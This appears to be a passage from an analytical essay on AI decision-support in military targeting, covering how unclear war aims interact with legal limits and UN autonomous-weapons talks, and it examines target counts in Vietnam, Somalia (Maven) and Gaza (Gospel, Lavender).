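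In his 2023 article, Lindsay responded to the arrival of ChatGPT by arguing that generative AI is still statistical prediction and that judgment "remains a consummately human task". He had been less sure a year earlier, when he asked in the Georgia Tech interview when people would automate judgment and whether parts of it could never be automated. Goldfarb has since qualified the economic argument. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models tools that enhance mental abilities, where such a tool may or may not complement judgment, depending on its type.

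Johnson (2022), by contrast, expects the boundary between machines that analyse and humans who decide to become increasingly blurred. COA-GPT, for example, shows an officer a plan with a score that already includes someone's view of what a lost ship is worth. Contributors to War on the Rocks go further and want advanced AI to shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, though they admit that humans often can't understand its most decisive recommendations. A commander who doesn't understand a plan will struggle to tell whether it serves his government's aim or a slightly different one.

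In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen defend human command by arguing that it needs abductive reasoning, which infers the most likely explanation from scattered clues. They say machine learning is instead inductive, generalising from past cases, and conclude that more data or computing power won't close the gap. This defence of human judgment is risky because it depends entirely on what machines can't do, and it would weaken if a model started to explain scattered clues as well as good officers do.

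Goldfarb and Lindsay could give a safer reply. When a language model proposes C = 19, it is in effect predicting what a government in this position would want. If the government has decided what it wants, staff can check the prediction by asking. If it hasn't, no answer is correct, and the number comes from patterns in the model's training data or from the wording of the prompt. The model may still give excellent advice, but staff who adopt its number are making a political choice that the government has not made.

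Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose a more hopeful use for such tools, as "thought partners" that help people reach the choice they would make on full reflection. In the invented war, ministers could use a model to see that the looser threshold would hit 255 more missile boats but add 45 mistaken strikes, and then decide whether they would accept that. Ministers who can't define C may well be able to make that decision. However, the proposal comes from behavioural economics and is about helping a person with his own preferences. A war aim has to satisfy a president, a legislature and several allies, who may still disagree after full reflection.

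### Scarce judgment

Even if AI makes judgment more valuable, armed forces won't necessarily have more of it. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of its AI tools mentally sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official told the outlet that pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict, and that about two weeks in, staffs are working through their target lists and demanding new ones. Around then, they most need someone to ask whether striking more targets still serves the aim.

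Some tools may leave people with less to judge. A user can in principle check whether a detector was right about a vehicle, and developers can retrain it if it was wrong. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* contrasts such detectors with language models that analyse intelligence and help plan operations, for which reliability is a much less adequate basis for trust. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes a stronger claim about agents built on such models. It contends that because an agent takes the initiative and interprets the data itself, the person who formally decides can no longer exercise effective judgment over that part of the process. In the invented war, an agent might interpret "keep the strait open" overnight as an instruction to watch the fishing ports, and gather its evidence accordingly. The officer could set the threshold carefully the next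 morning and still be choosing only among the boats the agent had looked for.

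## The case for limits that hold whatever the aim

Humanitarian lawyers also worry about rushed officers but draw a different lesson, that if governments will often fail to settle their aims, safety should rest on limits that work without them. These limits are the law of war, bans on certain uses of AI, and compulsory pauses. The main advocates are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war worldwide, and academic lawyers such as Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett. Their arguments are mostly about protecting civilians, but unclear aims strengthen their case.

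A limit that holds whatever the aim can protect against a change of aim that nobody notices. Suppose the detector that scores possible missile boats is bound by a rule against striking any craft with less than a 90% chance of being one. While the government wants the enemy's navy destroyed, the rule stops the force from striking the 300 craft scored at 85%, and the net value falls by 75 points, from 415 to 340. If the government then switches to talks and nobody resets the software, the rule raises the net value by 600 points, from −440 to 160. The rule is therefore worth having, on average, if the chance of an unnoticed change is above 75 / (75 + 600), or one in nine. A rule set at 80% would have changed nothing, but a force that often fights for unclear aims has good reason to adopt this kind of protection.

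### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant law is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. According to the Carnegie Council's *Ethics and Military Force* (2002), the United States still regards most of the text on distinction as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military targets. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians.

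Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an unexpectedly bad result doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to reduce civilian harm. The attacker must verify the target, choose weapons that limit this harm, warn civilians where feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if the expected harm turns out to be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

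Suppose a missile boat in the invented war is moored beside a fish market. The attackers first check that it is a missile boat. They then ask whether they could wait until the market closes or use a smaller warhead. Finally, they weigh the remaining danger to civilians against the value of destroying the boat. Dorsey (2025) insists in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that attackers follow this order, exhausting their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. She and Moffett complain in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that, because precautions take time, states tend to go straight to proportionality and accept some civilian harm.

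### Why a "military objective" is not an objective

An object is a "military objective", the law's term for a lawful target, if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Strategists also use "objective" for aims such as "reopen the strait", which are not objects that can be attacked. An enemy frigate can be a military objective in the legal sense even when sinking it would wreck negotiations.

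The legal test also excludes some targets a strategist might want to hit. Bombing the enemy's central bank might push the enemy government to negotiate, but that alone doesn't make the bank a lawful target. Vestner (2024) explains in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that lawyers take the word "definite" to exclude purely political advantages, along with potential or unspecified ones. For anyone worried about vague aims, this is the law's best feature, because a government that wants to "break the enemy's will" could justify attacking almost anything if political gains counted.

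Dorsey and Moffett fear that the category of lawful targets is growing. They coined "warification" to describe how activities, places and technologies outside traditional armed conflict come to count as legitimate parts of war. They argue that AI contributes when it treats behaviour patterns or links in data as signs of a military role. In the invented war, a program might flag a fishing cooperative because its members often telephone sailors. The law hasn't changed, but a weak inference has replaced evidence that the cooperative contributes to military action. Dorsey and Moffett don't oppose all military AI, but they want to know whether it enlarges the set of targets and removes the time for checks, and a count of accurate hits doesn't measure either.

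### When nobody can state the advantage

Proportionality is a weak point for this position, because an attack's military advantage partly depends on what the operation is for. Suppose a strike on six missile boats in harbour would probably kill four dockworkers. If the order is to destroy the navy, sinking six boats is plainly an advantage. If the order is to reopen the strait, the advantage depends on whether those boats threaten the shipping lane. If the government wants talks, the main benefit may be a stronger bargaining position, which is political and doesn't count as a military advantage.

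One solution is to define military advantage without mentioning the aim. Vestner cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that counts as an advantage any consequence of an attack that directly helps friendly operations or hinders the enemy's. Under that definition, the loss of six boats always counts. The test then stays the same when the aim changes, but a staff can keep justifying dockworkers' deaths by damage to a fleet that no longer matters to the government.

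Another way is to judge each strike by its part in a larger plan. When Britain and several other states ratified Protocol I, they declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its isolated parts. A commander can then count preparing the way for the minesweepers as part of the advantage of striking a radar station, but only if his plan is clear enough to show the connection.

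Humanitarian lawyers can reasonably reply that "concrete and direct" requires more certainty and a tighter causal link than "definite" alone. An officer who can't say what a strike would achieve militarily has nothing to weigh against the harm to the dockworkers, so he shouldn't approve it. On this reading, an unclear purpose makes the law stricter. In practice, though, a hurried officer can always truthfully write "degrades the enemy fleet", so the restraint works only if a superior or a legal adviser refuses to accept that justification.

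Precautions depend less on the war's aim. For example, planners can reduce the danger to civilians by striking a port after the dockworkers go home, whatever the government is fighting for. The exception is the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets, because the staff can't judge whether targets are similar without knowing what attacking them is meant to achieve.

### What software does to an open standard

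The law leaves much to the judgment of a "reasonable commander" who acts in good faith, but a program needs more exact standards. Vestner, who directs research at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects AI to turn legal standards into numbers. For instance, an armed force might treat a target as free of doubt once the software reports 80% certainty. He argues that the figure could never be below 50%, but the Protocol doesn't specify how much certainty it requires. A force might also treat a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing harm and would cause a large military disadvantage. Forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure, though a commander decides whether the number is acceptable.

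Researchers have also modelled the proportionality test. In the 2022 model that Vestner describes, military advantage has several components, including disruption of enemy activities, loss of the target's usefulness to the enemy and protection of one's own force. The model weights each component numerically by its relative importance. The following example is a simplified version of the harbour strike with invented scores.

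| | Score | Weight when the order is to destroy the navy | Weight when the order is to reopen the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy loses the use of the boats | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Disruption of minelaying | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Protection of own force | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total military advantage** | | **5.6** | **3.2** |
| **Expected civilian harm** | | **4** | **4** |
| **Result** | | **Permitted** | **Excessive** |

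The boats, the dockworkers and the formula are the same in both columns, but the verdict changes. The limit was supposed to work without the aim, but its weights depend on the aim, so they can go out of date like any other setting. Outdated weights are harder to catch than an outdated ranking, because an officer who sees the word "proportionate" may assume that a lawyer has settled the matter. The force could fix one set of weights for every aim, but it would then be counting damage for its own sake again.

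Vestner sees a possible benefit in this, because states would have to specify how they apply the law, allies would compare their settings, and the rules could become more definite. Taylor Woodcock is more sceptical. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* reports her conclusion that such systems currently can't make the contextual, value-laden judgments that proportionality requires. Her objection could weaken as models improve, but even a program as good as an experienced legal adviser would need someone to specify what military advantage the attack was meant to bring.

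### Bans and pauses

A ban on a particular weapon applies whatever the aim, so it requires no weighing. The ICRC (2022) has proposed limits on autonomous weapons that cover predictability, types of target, duration, geographical scope, situations of use and human supervision. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those with unpredictable effects. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature.

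The phrase "by nature" matters when war aims are unclear, because a frigate is a military objective by nature whatever the government wants. A fishing boat that lays mines is a military objective only because of its current use, which may end tomorrow. Under the ICRC's proposed rule, an autonomous weapon could attack the frigate, but a person would have to decide whether to attack the fishing boat. The ICRC wants a treaty to set this rule. Suppliers' terms of use and national policies on weapons autonomy can impose similar limits, but a company or a minister can change them.

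The argument for pauses is that checks need time. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The impossibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024) treats continuing evaluation as a minimum condition for fielding, and calls for procedures that let a force decline to use a system it hasn't properly tested. Hegseth's board, by contrast, can waive requirements to speed up fielding. A stricter rule would also require a pause whenever the aim changes. Staff could follow it without knowing the new aim, as long as they knew the old one no longer applied.

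A pause helps only if the people on duty can use it. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan calls for operators to have the training, time and authority to challenge a recommendation, and for records that outsiders can review. She notes that governments find it easier to affirm legal principles than to apply them.

### Could the limits themselves cost lives?

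Suppose a gunman on the fifth floor of a block of flats is firing at a rescue boat. A small autonomous drone might find him and kill only him, whereas a bomb would destroy several homes. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out the drone and could leave the commander with a worse choice. *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, records the more general argument from supporters of military AI that more precise targeting and better compliance with the law could reduce civilian suffering.

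There is also a legal objection. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* argues that every rule in the law of war already balances the need to fight effectively against the wish to avoid unnecessary harm. On that view, lawyers shouldn't invoke humanity as a limit on top of the rules. But this argument concerns how to read existing law, and states remain free to agree on a new balance.

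Cordula Droege, who heads the ICRC's work on international law, wants a treaty to prohibit a few things outright, above all the targeting of human beings by machines, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). She doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Under her rule, the commander could still send the drone if a person chose the gunman as the target. On some drones in Ukraine, AI already takes over for the final approach, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The rule would forbid the strike if nobody could choose the target, for example because the link failed before the drone had found the gunman.

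In such cases a fixed limit may well lead to more deaths. Its defenders can answer that commanders working at speed will also believe they have found an exception when they haven't. Armed forces could estimate how often each happens by reviewing past strikes. The result wouldn't settle the matter for Droege, who sees machines targeting people as crossing a moral boundary. ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, also question whether AI support and a faster tempo will benefit civilians.

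### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. In their *Joint call*, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president argued that without such a treaty, states could disagree about how the general rules apply. They asked governments to conclude a binding one by 2026.

Governments missed that date. They have held the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a UN committee. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions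 on systems that can't comply. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the final version after objections from Russia, the United States and others. Predictability is among the limits the ICRC most wants.

At the treaty's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.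 Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saying that a binding treaty is "still open". The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee. The Assembly decides by majority, but it can't compel the three opponents to join a treaty.

Decision-support systems are largely outside these talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the experts' draft of December 2025, describes an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A ranking program or a language model that drafts plans doesn't engage targets. An agentic staff tool would fit that description only if a force connected it to weapons it could fire. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support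 Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

Under the December draft's wording, a targeting cell that approves a machine's recommendation every 72 seconds isn't using an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes each time. A broader UN discussion does include decision-support software, since General Assembly Resolution 79/239 covers AI in the military domain as a whole and affirms that international law applies to it. The ICRC's submission under that resolution starts from existing law and allows for further legal or operational measures where states find gaps. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) had already proposed constraints on the design and use of decision-support systems, but these are suggestions to governments.

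## Target counts and war aims in Vietnam, Somalia and Gaza

The ranking programs that fall outside the UN talks exist mainly to help armed forces find more targets sooner. Hegseth and Sankar more or less assume that this helps win wars, while the other two camps are less sure. The best evidence comes from the American war in Vietnam, where researchers can estimate the effects of additional bombing. There is much less evidence from Somalia and Gaza.

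### How a count takes the place of an aim

A government that hasn't defined its aim still wants to know how the war is going. Officers have to report something every week, and strikes and bodies are easy to count. At first everybody knows that the count is a stand-in for progress. But it can replace the aim without anyone deciding that it should, as commanders start to compare units by it, ministers quote it to journalists, and officers who want promotion learn how to raise it.

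Counting does no harm when people know what they are trying to achieve. In the Second World War, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships, and the gunners shot down only about 4% of the aircraft that attacked them. By that measure the guns were hardly worth their cost. But Philip Morse and George Kimball, who wrote an early textbook on operations research, report that about 10% of the ships that fired back were sunk, compared with 25% of those that didn't. The guns were meant to protect ships, so ship losses were the right thing to count. If the navy hadn't decided what the guns were for, nobody could have known which figure mattered.

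In the invented war over the strait, suppose that analysts have a combined 60 hours a day to find targets. A small boat takes two hours to find and a store of mines takes 20, so they can find 30 boats or three stores. Suppose also that each boat destroyed lets an extra 0.05 tankers a day through the strait, and each store destroyed lets through an extra two. Destroying the boats would then let through 1.5 extra tankers a day, and destroying the stores would let through six. A unit whose superiors judge it by the number of targets struck will choose the boats. If new software halves the time it takes to find a boat, the unit can destroy 60 boats and let through three extra tankers a day instead of 1.5. That is still half the gain the unit would have made by using the old methods to find mines.

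Staff can also raise a count by loosening the standard for what belongs in it. The detector described earlier flagged 1,000 craft, and with the threshold at 0.80 the force struck 700 of them for a net value of 415 points. If a commander demands more targets and the staff strike all 1,000, they hit 823 missile boats and make 177 mistakes. This raises the count by 43% but cuts the net value by almost three-quarters, to 823 − 177 × 4 = 115 points.

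This can happen even if nobody programs the software to maximise strikes. Detectors work best on objects that are easy to photograph and label, and staff under pressure can lower the threshold for what counts as a target. If developers also train a ranking program on approved strikes as examples of good recommendations, it will learn to recommend what officers approve, regardless of what the strikes achieve.

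In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) describe the general error as confusing efficiency (saving time and labour) with efficacy (achieving what the war requires), a distinction they take from the military historian Martin van Creveld. They point out that precision-guided weapons made up 8% of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% in the 2003 Iraq War. But accuracy doesn't help if the target is somewhere else, and the precision strikes meant to kill Iraq's senior leaders in 2003 failed to do so and killed more than 100 bystanders.

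### Vietnam and the body count

The United States fought in Vietnam to prevent a communist takeover of the South. Its leaders had ruled out invading the North, and the war had no front line to track. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, hoping to reach a "crossover point" at which his troops would be killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. He needed a count of enemy dead to tell whether he was approaching that point.

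US troops in Vietnam counted bodies after a fight, or estimated the number killed by artillery or aircraft, and each headquarters added up the reports from its units. Officers knew that their superiors used these totals to compare units. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,889 enemy dead in an operation in the Mekong Delta but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 claimed deaths. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had commanded in Vietnam; 61% said that units often inflated the body count, and hardly any thought it a valid measure of progress.

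Even an honest count would have depended partly on how many losses the enemy was willing to accept, which Westmoreland could not control. Pentagon analysts found that communist forces started most of the firefights, so those forces could reduce their losses by fighting less. North Vietnam also had many young men reaching military age every year.

Vietnam is an awkward example of an undefined aim, because Westmoreland had a theory that connected the body count to the result his government wanted. The theory was probably wrong, and inflated reports made this harder to see, but even a clear statement of the war's aim would not have corrected it.

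### The Hamlet Evaluation System

American officials knew that the body count was a poor measure of whether the South's government controlled the countryside. In 1967 they introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure that directly. In its first version, American advisers graded each hamlet from A to E. At the end of the year, about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in places graded relatively secure. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. Good scores were little guide to what the enemy was about to do, but the offensive does not prove that the grades were wrong, since it mostly hit towns and the system covered hamlets.

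In a second version, from 1969, a computer did the scoring instead of the advisers. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2023) describes how it worked. Every quarter, a joint civilian and military agency collected 169 indicators for each place. The computer condensed these into scores from 1 to 5 for subjects such as enemy military activity, economic activity and public health, and rounded each to a whole number. It then used fixed tables to combine the scores in stages, first into six broader scores, then into one each for military, political and socioeconomic conditions, and finally into a single security score. One table entry, for example, turned a 2 and a 3 into a 2.

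Places that scored 1 were the least secure and got the highest priority for air strikes, while places that scored 5 got the lowest. Commanders also considered other factors. In the last quarter of 1969, they targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 places in the data.

The agency produced a rough measure of effectiveness, and the Air Force used it to help decide where to drop bombs. The score described how insecure a place was. Using it to set bombing priorities made sense only if bombing an insecure place would make it safer, and none of the 169 indicators tested that assumption.

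The rounding later let two economists test the effects of bombing. A score of 2.49 on a subject became a 2 and a score of 2.51 became a 3, and that small difference could change the final result. Air Force planners saw only rounded scores because the mainframe did not save or print the unrounded ones, according to the account quoted in Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016). Hamlets with scores barely low enough to be rounded down were substantially more likely to be bombed than near-identical hamlets with scores barely high enough to be rounded up. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to running an experiment that assigns bombing at random.

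Dell and Querubin found in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic life. They also compared neighbouring military regions where American forces had fought differently. Reliance on overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government than an approach that put more effort into winning people over.

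Dell and Querubin's results are the strongest evidence from the three cases that striking more targets can set back a war's aim, though they apply most directly to hamlets near a rounding threshold. Bombing an enemy division on the march could have had quite different effects. Dell and Querubin also say they can't tell from these results whether the gentler approach would have served American objectives better than staying out.

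The political scientists Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas used the system's scores in a separate study of hamlets bombed in September 1969. They too concluded that bombing had not helped the American side (Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). But they used the scores to measure who controlled each hamlet, so their conclusion depends on the scores being reliable.

Jia and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule was possible with information available at the time. They kept the original rule's stages and changed only its tables, looking for the rule that would produce the best results in security, the economy and civic life while limiting the risk of making some places worse off. Their rules rated most places as more secure than the original had and gave less weight to military factors. They concluded that the original was too pessimistic, which meant it put too many places high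 on the bombing list.

This conclusion calls for some caution because the original rule always gave the same score to the same inputs. Nobody could observe what would have happened to a place under a different score, so the researchers had to extrapolate. They also measured results in January 1970, only a few months after the new system came into use. The limitation more relevant to unclear aims is that they could improve the rule only after deciding which outcomes mattered, which they took to be security, the economy and civic life.

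The enemy could also fool the sensors behind such numbers. American forces scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply routes from the signals. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that this expensive project was mildly successful at best, and that troops on the ground easily fooled the sensors.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is one of the few wars in which the arrival of AI can be roughly dated. The first Maven software reached special operators at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, when American forces had been fighting in the country for over a decade, mostly against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared civilian harm before and after that date for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis together on 18 November 2026.

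Airwars collects local reports of strikes and attributes some of them to American forces. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, except deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other rows.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
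| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with so few strikes, the difference could easily be chance.

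*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article in The Intercept, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. It does not claim that AI caused the rise in deaths, although its headline could suggest this. It acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

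Shortly before Maven arrived, the first Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and at about the same time the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules alone could explain both the rise in strikes and the rise in deaths per strike. The rules had also changed in the earlier period, as The War Horse notes that the Obama administration widened the authority to strike in 2016.

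It isn't clear how much the troops used the software. Manson, whose book gives the date it arrived, also describes how the first users disconnected it. If they left it off for long, it can hardly have caused much of the rise. Manson also reports that the early models detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. The Intercept doesn't say whether these rates applied in Somalia, where developers had recorded the first training footage.

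The Intercept article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but gave no figures for Somalia. US Africa Command has long disputed Airwars' counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command then accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that the Pentagon's investigation of that strike found the troops had followed standard procedures. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths that it considers credible or that the military has confirmed, against five in the military's own count. The command stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders can no longer compare the two counts for new strikes.

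The analysis covers civilian deaths but not whether the extra strikes weakened al-Shabaab. Africa Command usually says its strikes "degrade" the group, a term that doesn't specify an end point. By late November 2026 it had announced at least 104 strikes that year, a record according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Yet al-Shabaab still holds large parts of the country, and in 2025 its fighters came within 40 kilometres of Mogadishu, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites The Guardian. Some analysts call this a strategic stalemate. The strikes may still be useful, since the group might have taken the capital without them, but the total of 104 doesn't show whether they are.

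During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was trained on his compound. The Maven software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the error was in judging why it was there.

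### Gospel, Lavender and the war in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from two reports that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, in November 2023 and April 2024. He interviewed intelligence officers, who remain anonymous, and no independent body has published an inspection of the software or its records.

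Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to strike. In November 2023 the Israeli military described Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. It said that the software extracts intelligence automatically and that an analyst compares its recommendations with his own findings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that Israel had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 fighting a new system produced 100 a day. About half of those were attacked.

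Israel's military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. That is roughly four times the daily rate of the 2014 war, when it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days. Gospel may have made the increase possible by keeping the military's target list from running out, but Israel had also decided to fight a much larger war.

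Lavender concerns people, and here the two accounts conflict.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military | What others can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and at its peak marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; no AI system identifies terrorists or predicts who is one | Both agree that a tool exists; its workings are unverified |
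| Human check | Often about 20 seconds for a junior suspect, mostly to confirm that he was male | Analysts must examine each target independently | Unverified |
| Error rate | About 10%, from a manual check of a sample | No published figure | Unverified |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 to 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some senior commanders | Case-by-case assessment; no strike if the expected harm is excessive | Partly supported by The New York Times |

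In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack but said it had acted lawfully. The report supports what the officers who described Lavender said about permitted civilian harm, but it doesn't confirm what they said about the software itself, because commanders can loosen such a limit with or without it.

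If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. That isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the military did not attack everyone on the list. The true error rate may also be higher. One officer told Abraham that the people who trained the program used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among their examples. A check that used an equally loose definition would count a marked civil defence worker as a correct result.

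The target production that Abraham's sources describe resembles the hypothetical case of the commander who wants all 1,000 boats. One officer said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people had a high enough score, the staff attacked at a lower threshold. If so, lowering the threshold increased the number of people the army could strike as militants, even though nothing in Gaza had changed. The limit on civilian deaths had a similar effect, because a higher limit lets a force attack a man at home with his family when it would otherwise have had to wait.

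Israel's government said it wanted to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, bring home the hostages and make sure that Gaza would not threaten Israel again. In September 2024 it added the return of Israelis who had fled their homes near Lebanon. These aims were less vague than those of the American campaign in Somalia, but they conflicted. Air strikes on tunnels and houses could kill hostages, and a deal to release them would leave Hamas in place. The cabinet also did not say who would govern Gaza afterwards, and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, publicly complained about this in May 2024. A month later the military's chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that anyone who thought Israel could eliminate Hamas was wrong. The prime minister's office replied that destroying Hamas's military and governing abilities was one of the aims the cabinet had set.

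A count of targets struck bears mainly on one of these aims, Hamas's ability to fight, and even there it shares the weakness of Westmoreland's body count. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. The number of losses is also disputed. Israeli officials had claimed that about 20,000 militants were dead. In August 2025 a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call found that an Israeli intelligence database had listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May. The military said the reported figures were incorrect. The lower figure is not a full count either, because a list of names would miss fighters whom nobody had identified.

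Military raids freed eight hostages alive, while negotiated deals freed well over 100, including the last 20 living hostages in October 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has argued that military pressure made the deals possible. He may be partly right, since a group that has lost most of its commanders has more reason to bargain. But being right about the pressure as a whole would not prove that the 15,000th target contributed anything, or that a shorter list wouldn't have led to the same deal sooner. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde asked in June 2025 why such intensive targeting had not yet made Hamas capitulate. The question was reasonable, though a slow result is weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

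### Why none of the cases isolates unclear aims

In each war, officers could report a rising number while the political result remained distant or disputed, and the people who produced the number could raise it by loosening a rule. The body count shows that a number can replace a war aim without AI, because soldiers inflated it with little more than a radio and a form. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde make a similar point about Afghanistan, where years of industrial-scale targeting did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. AI could still make the problem worse by letting the count grow faster than anyone can investigate what the strikes achieve.

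To separate the effects of unclear aims from those of AI, researchers would need to compare wars with clear and unclear aims, each fought with and without AI. The guns on merchant ships served a clear aim and the body count in Vietnam rested on a disputed theory, both without AI. The campaigns in Somalia after 2017 and in Gaza used AI, but their aims were open-ended or conflicting. None of these cases combines AI with a settled aim, so if the later campaigns went badly, nobody can tell how much was due to the aims and how much to the software.

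Other factors changed along with the technology. The United States loosened its targeting rules in Somalia at about the time Maven arrived, and Israel loosened its own after the worst attack in its history. Looser rules make target lists longer with or without software. The enemies, the terrain and the number of civilians nearby also differed. These three wars are famous partly because they went badly, so they may make counting look more harmful than it usually is.

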